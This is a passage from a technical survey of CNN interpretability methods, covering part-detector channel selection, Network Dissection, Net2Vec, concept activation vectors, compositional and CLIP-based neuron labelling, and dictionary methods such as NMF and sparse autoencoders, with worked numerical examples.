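Here $f_{j,j'}^{(p)}$ is the output of channel $p$ at position $(j,j')$, and $I_{x,y}$ is a pixel of the image. The gradient map has the same resolution as the image. Summing the channel's outputs before taking the gradient requires only one backward pass, instead of one for each of the 36 outputs. Simon and colleagues then fitted two Gaussian clusters to the map and took the centre of the more prominent one as the channel's position.

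To find a detector for a part, they chose the channel whose positions $\mu_i^k$ lay closest to the labelled positions $z_i$ in the training images:

$$\hat{k}=\operatorname*{argmin}_{k}\sum_{i}\lVert\mu_i^k-z_i\rVert^2$$

On CUB200-2011, the chosen channels had an average error of 0.16 times the bounding box's diagonal when the search was limited to the box, and 0.17 when it covered the full photograph. An earlier method, which copied part positions from similar training images, had an error of 0.18. A network trained from scratch only on the birds had an error of 0.36, so the useful detectors came from the larger and more varied set of photographs.

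The detectors were coarse, since the method used only five channels for the 15 parts labeled in the dataset. Channel 208 was the best match for the beak, crown, forehead, throat, nape, breast and both eyes. Another channel was used for the belly and both legs, and a third for both wings. Because a channel gives only one position per image, channel 208 is better described as a detector for the head region than as eight part detectors.

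The formula also returns a channel even when no good one exists. The best channel for the tail had an error of 0.33, not far below the 0.37 expected of two random points in a square. A researcher with labels can at least notice such a failure. The number of labels also matters. With the labelled training set, the errors for the parts of the head were between 0.10 and 0.17, but the same method had an error of 0.233 for birds' heads in Zhang and colleagues' test with three labels.

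With a bounding box around each bird, species classification was 62.5% accurate using the estimated part positions and 62.7% accurate using the true ones. Simon and colleagues also tried choosing channels without part labels, by checking how often each channel's estimated position fell inside or near the bounding box. On full photographs, accuracy was 41.6% without parts, 53.8% with channels chosen this way, and 60.2% with channels chosen using part labels.

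### Selecting channels by their arrangement

Simon and Rodner then removed the need for labels and boxes. They compute a gradient map for each channel in the same way, but take the location of its highest absolute value as the channel's position. If the whole map is zero, they treat the part as hidden. The gradient measures how sensitive the channel is to a pixel rather than how strongly it responds, so the position often, but not always, lies on the strongest peak of the feature map.

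The method has to choose useful channels from the 256 in AlexNet or the 512 in VGG-19. Many channels respond to the background, and how often they fire doesn't reveal this, since leaves are common in photographs of birds. Simon and Rodner look for channels whose positions form the same constellation in many images. Their model minimises

$$\sum_{i,v} s_{i,v}\sum_{p} b_{v,p}\,h_{i,p}\,\big\lVert\mu_{i,p}-(a_i+d_{v,p})\big\rVert^2$$

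where $\mu_{i,p}$ is the position of channel $p$ in image $i$, $a_i$ is a reference point for the object in that image, and $d_{v,p}$ is the usual displacement of the part from this point. A view $v$ is a way of seeing the object, such as from the front or from the side. The other three variables are switches with values of 0 or 1. They state whether image $i$ shows view $v$, whether view $v$ uses channel $p$, and whether channel $p$ is active in image $i$.

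The squared distance comes from a probabilistic model. Simon and Rodner assume that a selected channel's position follows a Gaussian around $a_i + d_{v,p}$, while an unselected channel could be anywhere in the image. Giving all the Gaussians the same variance reduces the problem to the sum above.

No formula gives the best values of all the variables at once, so the algorithm improves them in turn. It starts with each reference point at the centre of the image and with random views and channels. Then it repeats these steps until the selected channels stop changing:

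- The displacement $d_{v,p}$ becomes the average offset of the channel from the reference point in the images where the channel is used.
- The reference point $a_i$ becomes the average position that the selected channels predict for it.
- Each view keeps the $M$ channels with the smallest total squared error.
- Each image goes to the view that fits it best.

The result depends on the starting values, so Simon and Rodner run the procedure five times and keep the best model. They learn a separate model for each class, with five views and ten channels per view. For classification, they keep the ten channels that the models use in the most images.

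This last step matters because the published objective favours channels that rarely fire. A channel adds nothing to the sum for images where it is inactive. If it fires in only one image of a class, the displacement can match that image perfectly, so the channel's total error is zero. Keeping the channels used in the most images should remove most of these cases.

### What the constellations add to classification

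To classify a photograph, Simon and Rodner cut out square patches around the selected positions. They feed the patches and the whole image through the network and give the resulting features to a linear classifier. They compared this with using no parts and with choosing channels at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Network | No parts | Random channels | Constellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
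| CUB200-2011 | AlexNet | 52.2 | 60.3 | 68.5 |
| CUB200-2011 | VGG-19 | 71.9 | 79.4 | 81.0 |
| NA Birds | GoogLeNet | 63.9 | not reported | 76.3 |
| Stanford Dogs | AlexNet | 55.9 | 63.3 | 68.6 |
| Oxford Pets | VGG-19 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Oxford Flowers | VGG-19 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 95.3 |
| Caltech-256 | AlexNet | 71.4 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

The constellation gave the highest accuracy in every case. On NA Birds, which has 555 categories, it slightly beat an earlier result of 75.0% that relied on part labels in both training and testing. On CUB200-2011, its accuracy of 81.0% was 3.1 points higher than that of the best previous method that used no part or box labels.

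However, random channels account for much of the improvement. With VGG-19 on CUB200-2011, they provide 7.5 of the 9.1 points gained over using no parts, and a consistent arrangement adds the other 1.6. With AlexNet, the two contributions are about equal. On Caltech-256, which covers many kinds of everyday objects, the arrangement adds almost nothing. Looking closely at several places in the image evidently helps, even if nobody has checked that they are parts.

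Simon and Rodner also used the constellations to choose training images. They generated many candidate boxes for each photograph and kept those that contained at least three of the predicted parts, about 48 per photograph on CUB200-2011. AlexNet reached 68.0% accuracy after further training on these boxes, compared with 67.2% after training on crops that people had marked and 63.8% without further training. The predicted parts must lie on the bird fairly often. But neither this test nor the classification results measure whether a channel responds to only one part, which the claim about the filter loss depends on.

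### How mixed filters pass through the two methods

Simon and Rodner's method assumes that a single channel corresponds to one part. They call this a current limitation and suggest combining several channels to locate parts more accurately. That would help when several filters respond to the same part, but it would not separate different parts that activate the same filter.

Whether the model selects a mixed filter depends on which of its meanings provides the position in each image. Suppose a channel responds to a cat's head, which lies 0.3 image heights above the reference point, and to its legs, which lie 0.3 below. If the position falls on the head in eight of ten images and on the legs in the other two, the best single displacement is 0.18 above the reference point, and the total squared error is 0.58. A channel that always lies within 0.05 of its expected position has a total error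 of at most 0.025 over the same ten images, so the model would select it over the mixed channel.

If the position falls on the head in all ten images, the model keeps the channel, even though the channel also responds to legs. Using several views can also hide the problem. If the position falls on the head in frontal photographs and on the legs in side photographs, the channel can fit both views perfectly, because each view has its own displacement. The method therefore filters out channels whose positions are inconsistent within a view, but it does not show whether each remaining channel responds to only one part.

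Both methods need parts to keep a stable arrangement. The constellation model uses that arrangement to accept or reject whole channels, so an accepted channel may still mix several parts. The explanatory graph uses it to divide the activations within a channel, and can keep the head and the legs as separate nodes. The constellation model is therefore the weaker alternative to the filter loss because, unlike the explanatory graph, it isn't designed to give each feature a single meaning.

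## Matching filters and directions to labelled concepts

With the explanatory graph and the constellation model, a person must work out afterwards what each response means. In other mining methods, researchers first choose a concept such as "head", collect images that show it, and search a trained network for a filter or direction that responds to it. A direction is a weighted combination of the filters in one layer. Zhang and colleagues did not include these methods when they compared the filter loss with others, but research using these methods tests their assumption that a single filter is the right unit to give a meaning to.

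### Scoring filters against the Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues assembled the Broden dataset for Network Dissection. It has 63,305 images and labels for 1,197 concepts, which are scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and most of the others apply to individual pixels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". The labels leave out words such as "left", so they can't be used to distinguish a filter for left legs from one for all legs.

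Bau and colleagues run every image through the network and enlarge each feature map to the size of the image. For each concept, they compute the IoU between the pixels labelled with that concept and the pixels where the filter's activation is above its 0.5% threshold, using only images that have labels of the same type as the concept. They name the filter after the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU is above 0.04.

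The activation threshold limits how high the IoU can be, so the cut-off of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks. Suppose a filter is active on 0.5% of the relevant pixels and a concept covers 5% of them. Even if every active pixel lies on the concept, the IoU is only 0.1. A filter that fired at random places would have an IoU of about 0.005, so 0.04 is well above chance. But the filter can reach 0.04 with only 42% of its active region on the concept. The other 58% may lie on something unrelated, so a labelled filter can still be mixed.

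Zhou and colleagues counted the filters that people could interpret in each layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places:

| Type of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
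| All interpretable filters | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Three quarters of the filters in the top layer had a meaning people could recognise, but only 16 of the 256 filters detected parts. The automatic labels were less reliable than the human ones. Raters approved of 37% of them in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% for descriptions people wrote.

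Many filters detect the same object as another filter. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, Bau and colleagues found 81 object detectors among the 256 filters of the top layer, but these detected only 40 different objects. Of the architectures compared, residual networks had the most distinct detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more distinct detectors than networks trained on objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects.

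Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, repeated the analysis on a VGG-16 trained on scenes, using a larger vocabulary and a segmentation model to label the pixels. The filters of the top convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers below, the filters matched only 28 objects but 25 parts, the most parts of any layer. The difference in parts is small, but it suggests that an ordinary network represents the widest range of parts below its top layer, where Zhang and colleagues apply the filter loss.

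Whether a filter counts as an object detector also depends on the measure of selectivity. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, report that the measures give different estimates and have led researchers to different conclusions.

### Whether the network uses what its filters detect

A filter can have a high overlap score without affecting the network's decisions. Bau and colleagues therefore set the output of selected filters in the VGG-16 to zero and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. For ski resorts, the four most important filters detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the 20 most important filters lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the other 492 instead lowered it only to 77.7%.

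Removing each scene's 20 most important filters left an average accuracy of 53.0% across all 365 kinds of scene. Filters that mattered for many scenes matched concepts better than filters that mattered for only one or none.

In the scene network, the clearest filters tended to be shared between categories. This fits poorly with the filter loss, which ties each filter to a single category. However, scene categories share whole objects, so the pattern may be weaker in a network that distinguishes animals.

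### Rotating the filters

Before Network Dissection, there was evidence that single filters were no easier to interpret than random directions. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared single units with random directions, partly in a network trained on handwritten digits. The images that most strongly activated a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those that most strongly activated a single unit. If that were generally true, it would make little sense to assign a meaning to each filter, since almost any combination of filters would be just as interpretable.

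Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the top convolutional layer of an AlexNet. At each position in an image, the layer produces a list of 256 activations, $x$. They replaced it with

$$x' = Qx$$

where $Q$ is a random 256 × 256 rotation matrix. Each new feature is a weighted combination of all 256 filters, with a typical weight of about 1/16, positive or negative. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer can reverse it by applying $Q^T$.

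The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors than the original. Rotating the layer in small steps reduced the number of detectors gradually. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on places and on objects, and the number fell in both. To check that the rotated features were still useful to a network, they also retrained the layers above. Accuracy was then 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

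The earlier study probably reached a different conclusion because it relied on the images with the strongest activations. Zhou and colleagues present a rotated direction whose top images all seem to show heads, although across the whole dataset it overlaps with heads less than a single filter does.

The filters of an ordinary network are therefore a privileged basis, meaning that they match concepts better than random directions do. This is probably because the network replaces negative values with zero separately for each filter, which makes training more likely to align features with filters. But the comparison is a weak test, because a random direction mixes all 256 filters, and even a filter with two or three meanings could easily do better. The experiment also doesn't show that filters are the best directions in the layer, since it tested only random alternatives.

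### Learning a combination of filters for each concept

Net2Vec, which Fong and Vedaldi introduced in 2018, looks for better directions. For each concept $c$, it learns a weight for every filter and adds up the weighted maps:

$$m_c(p) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,a_k(p)$$

Here $a_k(p)$ is the activation of filter $k$ at position $p$, after the same 0.5% threshold that Network Dissection uses. Training adjusts the weights to make the combined map $m_c$ match the concept's labelled pixels as closely as possible.

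In *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'*, Fong and Vedaldi compared these combinations with the best single filter for each of 682 concepts in AlexNet. The combinations matched most concepts better, raising IoU by up to about 0.4. For comparison, Bau and colleagues show two of the best-matching filters in a residual network for each of five objects, and the highest of these ten IoU scores is 0.293.

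Part of the gain comes from the extra training, because Net2Vec fits up to 256 weights to a concept, while the single filter is only selected. The combination did worse than the single filter for a considerable number of concepts. Most of these were small, covering about 1% of an image, or had few training examples. Small parts such as eyes are hard for this method because a map in AlexNet's top layer has only 13 × 13 positions, so 1% of the image is less than two positions.

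The number of filters needed varies with the task and the concept. When Fong and Vedaldi tested whether a concept was present in an image, average accuracy levelled off at about 40 to 50 filters. When they outlined objects, results for airplanes and sofas kept improving with more filters, while birds and cows needed only a few. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses a version of Net2Vec with 16 filters per concept, the number Fong and Vedaldi recommended for objects.

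Fong and Vedaldi also looked for filters that matched several concepts. In the top convolutional layer, 13 of the 256 filters had an IoU above 0.15 for at least two. These are some of them:

| Filter | Concepts and IoU |
|---|---|
| 32 | swimming pool 0.31, aquarium 0.26, pool table 0.26 |
| 55 | tunnel 0.21, washing machine 0.18 |
| 66 | sheep 0.21, horse 0.21, cow 0.20 |
| 109 | dog 0.19, cat 0.17 |
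| 248 | labyrinth 0.28, swirly 0.18, bicycle 0.18, steering wheel 0.15, paisley 0.15 |

A filter that matches several labels may still detect one consistent thing. Fong and Vedaldi think that filter 66 responds to the torso of a farm animal, and they describe another filter as responding to circular, swirling patterns that have no obvious name. Filter 32 may detect large, evenly coloured surfaces. A researcher who counted labels would call all three filters mixed.

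The filter loss requires each filter to detect one part, but it allows many filters to detect the same part, such as the head. The need for many filters per concept is therefore a greater problem for the constellation model, which relies on one channel per part.

The filter loss rules out sharing between categories, so filter 66 would have to specialise in just one of sheep, horses or cows. Researchers could use Net2Vec to test whether the loss works as intended. If it does, the filters in an interpretable CNN with large weights for "head" should have almost no weight for "leg".

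### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced another way to find a direction, using example images without outlines. To study the concept "striped", a researcher collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, records a layer's output for each, and then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of outputs. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

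The next step measures whether the network's score for a category depends on this direction. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output for image $x$ and $h_k$ is the part of the network that turns this output into a score for category $k$, the sensitivity is

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

A positive sensitivity means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the category's score. In a layer with only two outputs, a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8) would give a sensitivity of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The final score is the share of images in the category with a positive sensitivity. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs have one, the final score is 0.9, however small the sensitivities are.

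Unlike Network Dissection, this method tests whether a concept matters to a network's decision. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing whether the concept "woman" matters when a network classifies an image as showing a doctor. Users can choose the concept after training, so the method also works on networks that are already trained.

A linear classifier can find a direction even when the images share no concept. The top convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces 100,352 numbers per image, and a concept may have fewer than a hundred examples. With so many more numbers than images, the classifier can separate almost any two sets, including two random ones. Researchers therefore repeat the calculation with different random images and test whether the scores differ from those of meaningless directions. A direction that passes this test may still represent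 something that often appears with the concept, such as the grass behind most of the striped animals.

### Describing a filter with a logical formula

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas still describe single filters, but they combine Broden-style labels with AND, OR and NOT. They search for the formula whose matching pixels overlap best with the filter's active region.

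An invented example shows the calculation. Over a set of images, a filter is active on 100 units of area, of which 50 lie on cats' heads, 30 on cats' legs and 20 on the background. The heads of all animals cover 200 units, including 70 for cats. Legs cover 150, including 50 for cats, and whole cats cover 250. The overlaps are:

| Formula | Area of formula | Shared area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| leg | 150 | 30 | 30/220 = 0.14 |
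| head | 200 | 50 | 50/250 = 0.20 |
| cat | 250 | 80 | 80/270 = 0.30 |
| head OR leg | 350 | 80 | 80/370 = 0.22 |
| head AND cat | 70 | 50 | 50/120 = 0.42 |
| (head OR leg) AND cat | 120 | 80 | 80/140 = 0.57 |

Network Dissection would label this filter "cat", which hides both meanings. The formula in the last row describes them accurately and has nearly twice the overlap.

The 1,197 concepts form about 1.7 billion ordered triples, even before counting the choice of operators, so Mu and Andreas use a beam search. They keep the ten best formulas at each length and try to extend each by one concept. In the example, keeping only the best formula would fail because the search would continue from "head AND cat", and adding "OR leg" would lower the IoU to 0.33 by including the legs of every other animal. The best formula extends "head OR leg", which scores poorly on its own. *Guaranteed Optimal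 Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) includes a faster search that estimates each candidate's overlap in advance and skips those that can't enter the beam.

Unlike an explanatory graph, a formula with OR describes a mixed filter without separating its meanings. The formula also doesn't show whether the filter has more than one meaning or a single meaning that the labels can't express. For example, Mu and Andreas's method would probably describe filter 66 as "sheep OR horse OR cow", although the filter may only detect a certain kind of torso.

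### Labels from vision-language models

Both Network Dissection and compositional explanations require images with outlined concepts, as *CoSy* (2024) points out. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), by Oikarinen and Weng, avoids this requirement by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP converts images and texts into vectors, which are similar when an image and a text match.

The method needs a set of unlabelled images and a list of words. It first computes how well every image $i$ fits every word $j$:

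$$P_{i,j} = I_i \cdot T_j$$

where $I_i$ and $T_j$ are CLIP's vectors for the image and the word. Then it averages the feature map of filter $k$ over all positions for each image, which gives a list of activations $q_k$. The label is the word whose column in $P$ is most similar to this list. If a filter responds strongly to the same photographs that CLIP matches with "cat", it becomes a cat filter.

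This method is more convenient but less suited to identifying parts. It averages each filter's response over the map, which discards its position, and CLIP compares the word with the whole photograph. If nearly every photograph of a cat shows its head, the columns for "cat" and "cat's head" are very similar, and the method can hardly distinguish a filter that detects cats from one that detects their heads.

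Cropping the images helps with this. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tested a method that crops each example to the region where the neuron responds, and suggests that cropping gives the method an advantage for object parts. The test covered the first 200 neurons in the last feature layer of two residual networks and three VGG networks. On the VGG networks, however, the method often did worse than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT when the labels came from a large vocabulary such as Broden's.

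Recent evaluations do not support a single accuracy figure for such labels in middle layers, where the correct labels are unknown. A neuron in the final layer of a classifier stands for a category, so researchers can compare its automatic label with the category's name. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) warns that this test does not measure accuracy in earlier layers. It also measures how consistently a proposed concept activates a neuron, which can be done in any layer. Its own method beat six others on this measure, including Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, but the result needs independent confirmation because it comes from the method's creators.

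*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applied Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect to a residual network, using 100 random resamples of the images. CLIP-Dissect gave more varied labels and sometimes found concepts that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding". But it also tended towards abstract words such as "bibliographic" and "fostering", and it is unclear what a filter for "fostering" would detect in a photograph.

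CLIP-Dissect assigns a word to every neuron, even those without a clear meaning, so *From Colors to Classes* (2025) ignores labels whose similarity score is too low. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to propose and revise labels, compares three labelling methods on neurons of a vision transformer, a network without convolutional filters. It scores each label by the probability that an image of the concept activates the neuron more than another image does. In the published examples, the scores range from 0.56 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. Some automatic labels are therefore little better than chance, and the label alone doesn't show how well it fits the neuron.

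### Missing concepts and weaker activations

All these methods depend on which concepts are labelled. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a filter scores poorly if it matches something people understand but Broden does not include. A low score therefore doesn't show that a filter is meaningless. This matters for the filter loss because its filters may learn to respond to parts that have no label.

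According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to write a detailed description of each neuron instead of choosing from a list. But it bases the description on the images that activate the neuron most, which may not be typical.

Fong and Vedaldi's best filter for "train" in AlexNet overlapped with trains better than any other filter, but the first image of a train ranked only 27th among the images that activated it most. Its top images would therefore have given a wrong impression of its best label.

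The opposite error is more likely with mixed filters. In the invented cat map, a threshold between the two peaks would leave only the head for Network Dissection to label. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) addresses this by dividing a filter's activations into five ranges and finding a formula for each range. The formula for a lower range could then include "leg", if that is among the labels.

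*Beyond Top Activations* also surveys the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, which lets a language model generate or edit images while it investigates a neuron. In principle, the model could remove the head from a photograph of a cat and check whether the filter still responds to the legs.

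## Learning a dictionary of directions without labels

Net2Vec and concept activation vectors can find a direction only for a concept that someone has chosen and illustrated with examples. Dictionary methods use only the activations to search for a set of directions whose weighted sums reproduce a layer's output, and a person decides afterwards what each direction means. Explanatory graphs also need no labels, but they separate a filter's meanings by the positions of its peaks, while a dictionary separates them by which other filters respond at the same position.

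### Activations as weighted sums

Researchers collect a layer's activation vectors, each of which lists the responses of all its filters at one position, from many images and stack them as the rows of a matrix $A$. They then look for two matrices whose product comes close to it:

$$A \approx UV$$

Each of the $k$ rows of $V$ is one direction in the dictionary, and each row of $U$ holds the weights of those directions at one position. The reconstruction error measures what the product misses:

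$$\lVert A-UV\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(A_{ij}-(UV)_{ij}\big)^2}$$

Suppose that a layer has only two filters. The first responds to both heads and wheels, and the second responds only to heads. One unit of "head" produces the activations (1, 1), and one unit of "wheel" produces (1, 0). At a position whose receptive field covers a head and a wheel, the layer's output is (3, 1), which is

$$(3,1) = 1\cdot(1,1) + 2\cdot(1,0)$$

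The head contributes 1 and the wheel contributes 2 to the first filter's activation of 3. The second filter makes it possible to separate these contributions. If it responded to wheels as strongly as the first filter does, heads and wheels would both produce the direction (1, 1), and no method could distinguish them using the activations.

Nobody knows the directions in advance, and a single activation vector is not enough to determine them. For example, the vector (3, 1) also equals 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1), where the dictionary consists of the two filters themselves. That dictionary reproduces every activation without error but adds no explanation beyond the filters, so a low reconstruction error does not show that a dictionary is useful.

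More data helps only with a further assumption. Suppose we add two positions with only a head, (1, 1) and (2, 2), and one with only a wheel, (4, 0). The head-and-wheel dictionary describes all four positions with five nonzero weights, while the dictionary of filters uses seven. A method that favors sparsity, meaning few nonzero weights, would select the head-and-wheel dictionary. Other methods restrict $U$ and $V$ differently, and these restrictions largely determine which directions they find.

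### Clustering image segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which explains one category at a time. ACE divides each of 50 photographs of the category three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects, which gives about 7,250 segments in total. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full image, ignoring its proportions, and records its activations in an upper layer of Inception-V3, a CNN. It then groups segments with similar activations using the K-means algorithm and discards those far from the centre of their group. It uses concept activation vectors to score how much each group matters to the network's prediction of the category.

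In ACE, the rows of $A$ stand for segments instead of positions. K-means requires each row of $U$ to have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so it replaces every vector with the average of its group. With two groups, it would divide the four invented vectors into (1, 1) and (2, 2), which average (1.5, 1.5), and (3, 1) and (4, 0), which average (3.5, 0.5). The position that shows a head and a wheel then counts only as a wheel. The reconstruction error is 24% of the size of the original activations.

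Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet categories. The lettering on police vans was important for classifying them, but the asphalt was not. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images they inspected contained a jersey. When they kept only the five most important groups of segments in new images, the network reached roughly 80% of its original accuracy. Removing those five groups made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

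They also placed examples from a category's four most important groups at random on a blank image. For 20 of the categories, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages. The network can evidently identify some objects without the stable arrangement of parts that explanatory graphs and constellations rely on.

ACE handles mixed filters better than a method that labels filters one by one, because it compares whole activation vectors. But it gives each segment only one meaning, and it loses an unknown amount of information by discarding segments. The segments are also unnatural inputs, so a wheel that fills the whole image may not produce the same activations as a wheel on a car.

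### Directions without negative weights

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced the segments with the activation vectors from all positions. This is a different group from the one behind the filter loss, and its method is known as ICE. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which minimises the reconstruction error under the constraints

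$$U \ge 0, \qquad V \ge 0$$

Since no direction can cancel another, each one has to represent something that adds to the activations. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard alternative, allows negative weights but requires all directions to be perpendicular. It could not return both "head" and "wheel" in the invented layer, because (1, 1) and (1, 0) are 45 degrees apart.

For a new image, ICE keeps $V$ fixed and finds the best non-negative weights. It can then pass the reconstructed activations through the rest of the network and compare the result with the original prediction, which ACE cannot do. Ruihan Zhang and colleagues tested this on two versions of ResNet-50, for all 1,000 ImageNet categories and for 200 bird species, with between 5 and 50 directions per category. PCA preserved the predictions best. NMF came close, though it fell further behind as the number of directions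 grew, and clustering did worst. With 30 or more directions, PCA and NMF lowered accuracy by 2–5%, although the test considered only five candidate categories. But in their test with people, PCA's directions were the hardest to interpret.

ICE normally uses the last convolutional layer. The network averages this layer's output over all positions, then turns the average into scores with one linear layer. Both steps are linear, so each score splits exactly into a contribution from each direction plus one from the reconstruction error. Suppose the category "car" gives the two invented filters weights of 2 and −3. The vector (3, 1) then contributes 6 − 3 = 3 to the score. Splitting this 3 by direction instead of by filter shows the evidence from each part, with −1 from one unit of head and 4 from two units of wheel.

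Quanshi Zhang and colleagues' decision tree needs this second kind of evidence, which they obtained by naming each filter of an interpretable CNN after one part. A dictionary could provide such evidence for an ordinary network if its directions correspond to parts and the reconstruction error contributes little to the score.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF, but applies it to random rectangular crops. The crops come from images that the network assigns to a category, correctly or not, and each filter's activations are averaged over each crop before factorisation. *CRAFT* avoids ACE's segments because filling in the area around a segment can create artefacts.

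They also criticise ICE for treating grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. ICE's formula does not require this, because it uses the same directions at every position. The two kinds of grass would need separate directions only if the filters responded differently to them.

CRAFT can also use middle layers to separate concepts that the top layer has mixed. A network has to bring all images of a category together near its output, which can merge several concepts into one direction. When a direction is hard to interpret, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops where its weight is highest and factorise their activations from an earlier layer. For example, a vague concept found in images of parachutes may split into several clearer ones.

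To measure whether the network uses a direction, they multiply all the weights in $U$ by random numbers $m_j$ between 0 and 1. The total Sobol index is the share of the resulting variance in the category's score $Y$ that involves direction $j$, alone or together with others:

$$S_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid m_i,\ i\neq j)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

In the car example, $Y = -m_{\text{head}} + 4\,m_{\text{wheel}}$, so the index is 1/17 (0.06) for the head and 16/17 (0.94) for the wheel. The index has no sign, so it doesn't show that the head counts against "car".

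In one of their examples, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential directions represented dirt and ski pants, and people in ski pants often appear in photographs of snow shovels. A heatmap would have shown which parts of the image influenced the classification, but not that the network had represented the spacesuit as ski pants.

NMF does not have a unique solution, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. The usual algorithm improves $U$ and $V$ in turn until it reaches a local minimum, which depends on where it started. In the invented layer, the filters' own directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), satisfy the constraints and give zero reconstruction error, so non-negativity alone would not be enough for the algorithm to find the directions for heads and wheels.

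### Comparing the factorisations

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that ACE, ICE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders all fit the form $A \approx UV$ with different constraints. They compared PCA, K-means and NMF on the penultimate layer of three CNNs (ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2), for ten ImageNet categories. The table gives the range over the three networks:

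| Method | Constraint | Relative reconstruction error | Share of zero weights | Change between subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | perpendicular directions | 0.54–0.73 | 0 | 0.38–0.43 |
| K-means | one direction per vector | 0.66–0.84 | 0.95 | 0.04–0.08 |
| NMF | no negative values | 0.57–0.75 | 0.44–0.68 | 0.14–0.17 |

The paper describes the sparsity score as the proportion of nonzero weights, but the K-means score of 0.95 makes sense only as the proportion of zeros. K-means uses one direction at a time, so this score implies a dictionary of 20 directions. The last column shows how much matched directions differed between versions of each dictionary learned on different subsets of the images.

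Fel and colleagues recommend NMF as the best compromise, and their results support this. NMF reconstructs activations almost as well as PCA, and its directions change much less when the images change. In another test, of whether the reconstructed activations resemble real ones, NMF matched K-means on two of the three networks. But even NMF's lowest error, 0.57, is more than half the size of the activations, so twenty directions leave out much of what a layer with hundreds or thousands of filters computes.

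They also repeated the measurements at four depths of ResNet-50 and found that the last block generally gave the best results. The evidence for NMF is therefore strongest at the last block and weaker for the middle layers that CRAFT uses to refine its concepts.

Their examples include features that the filter loss would not produce. In 90% of the lemon images, the most important direction represented the texture of the peel. Another direction represented piles of round, yellow objects, and the network correctly classified only 40% of the images that this direction dominated. Both directions help to explain the network's decisions, although neither represents a single compact part.

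### How a sparse autoencoder works

The factorisations above usually find a few dozen directions for one category. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands for all categories together. It is a small network trained on the activation vectors of a larger one, whose weights do not change. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of feature activations $z$, and its decoder uses them to reconstruct the vector:

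$$z = \sigma(W x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} z_j\, v_j + c$$

Here $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero, $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $b$ and $c$ are learned constants. In the notation of the factorisations, $z$ is a row of $U$ and the directions $v_j$ are the rows of $V$.

For the invented layer, the encoder could compute

$$z_{\text{head}} = \max(x_2,0), \qquad z_{\text{wheel}} = \max(x_1-x_2,0)$$

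The vector (3, 1) then gives one unit of head and two of wheel. To isolate wheels, the encoder subtracts the head filter's activation from the mixed filter's. Once trained, it computes these weights with one multiplication and a comparison with zero, whereas NMF would have to solve a new optimisation problem for every image.

In the original version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total feature activation:

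$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j$$

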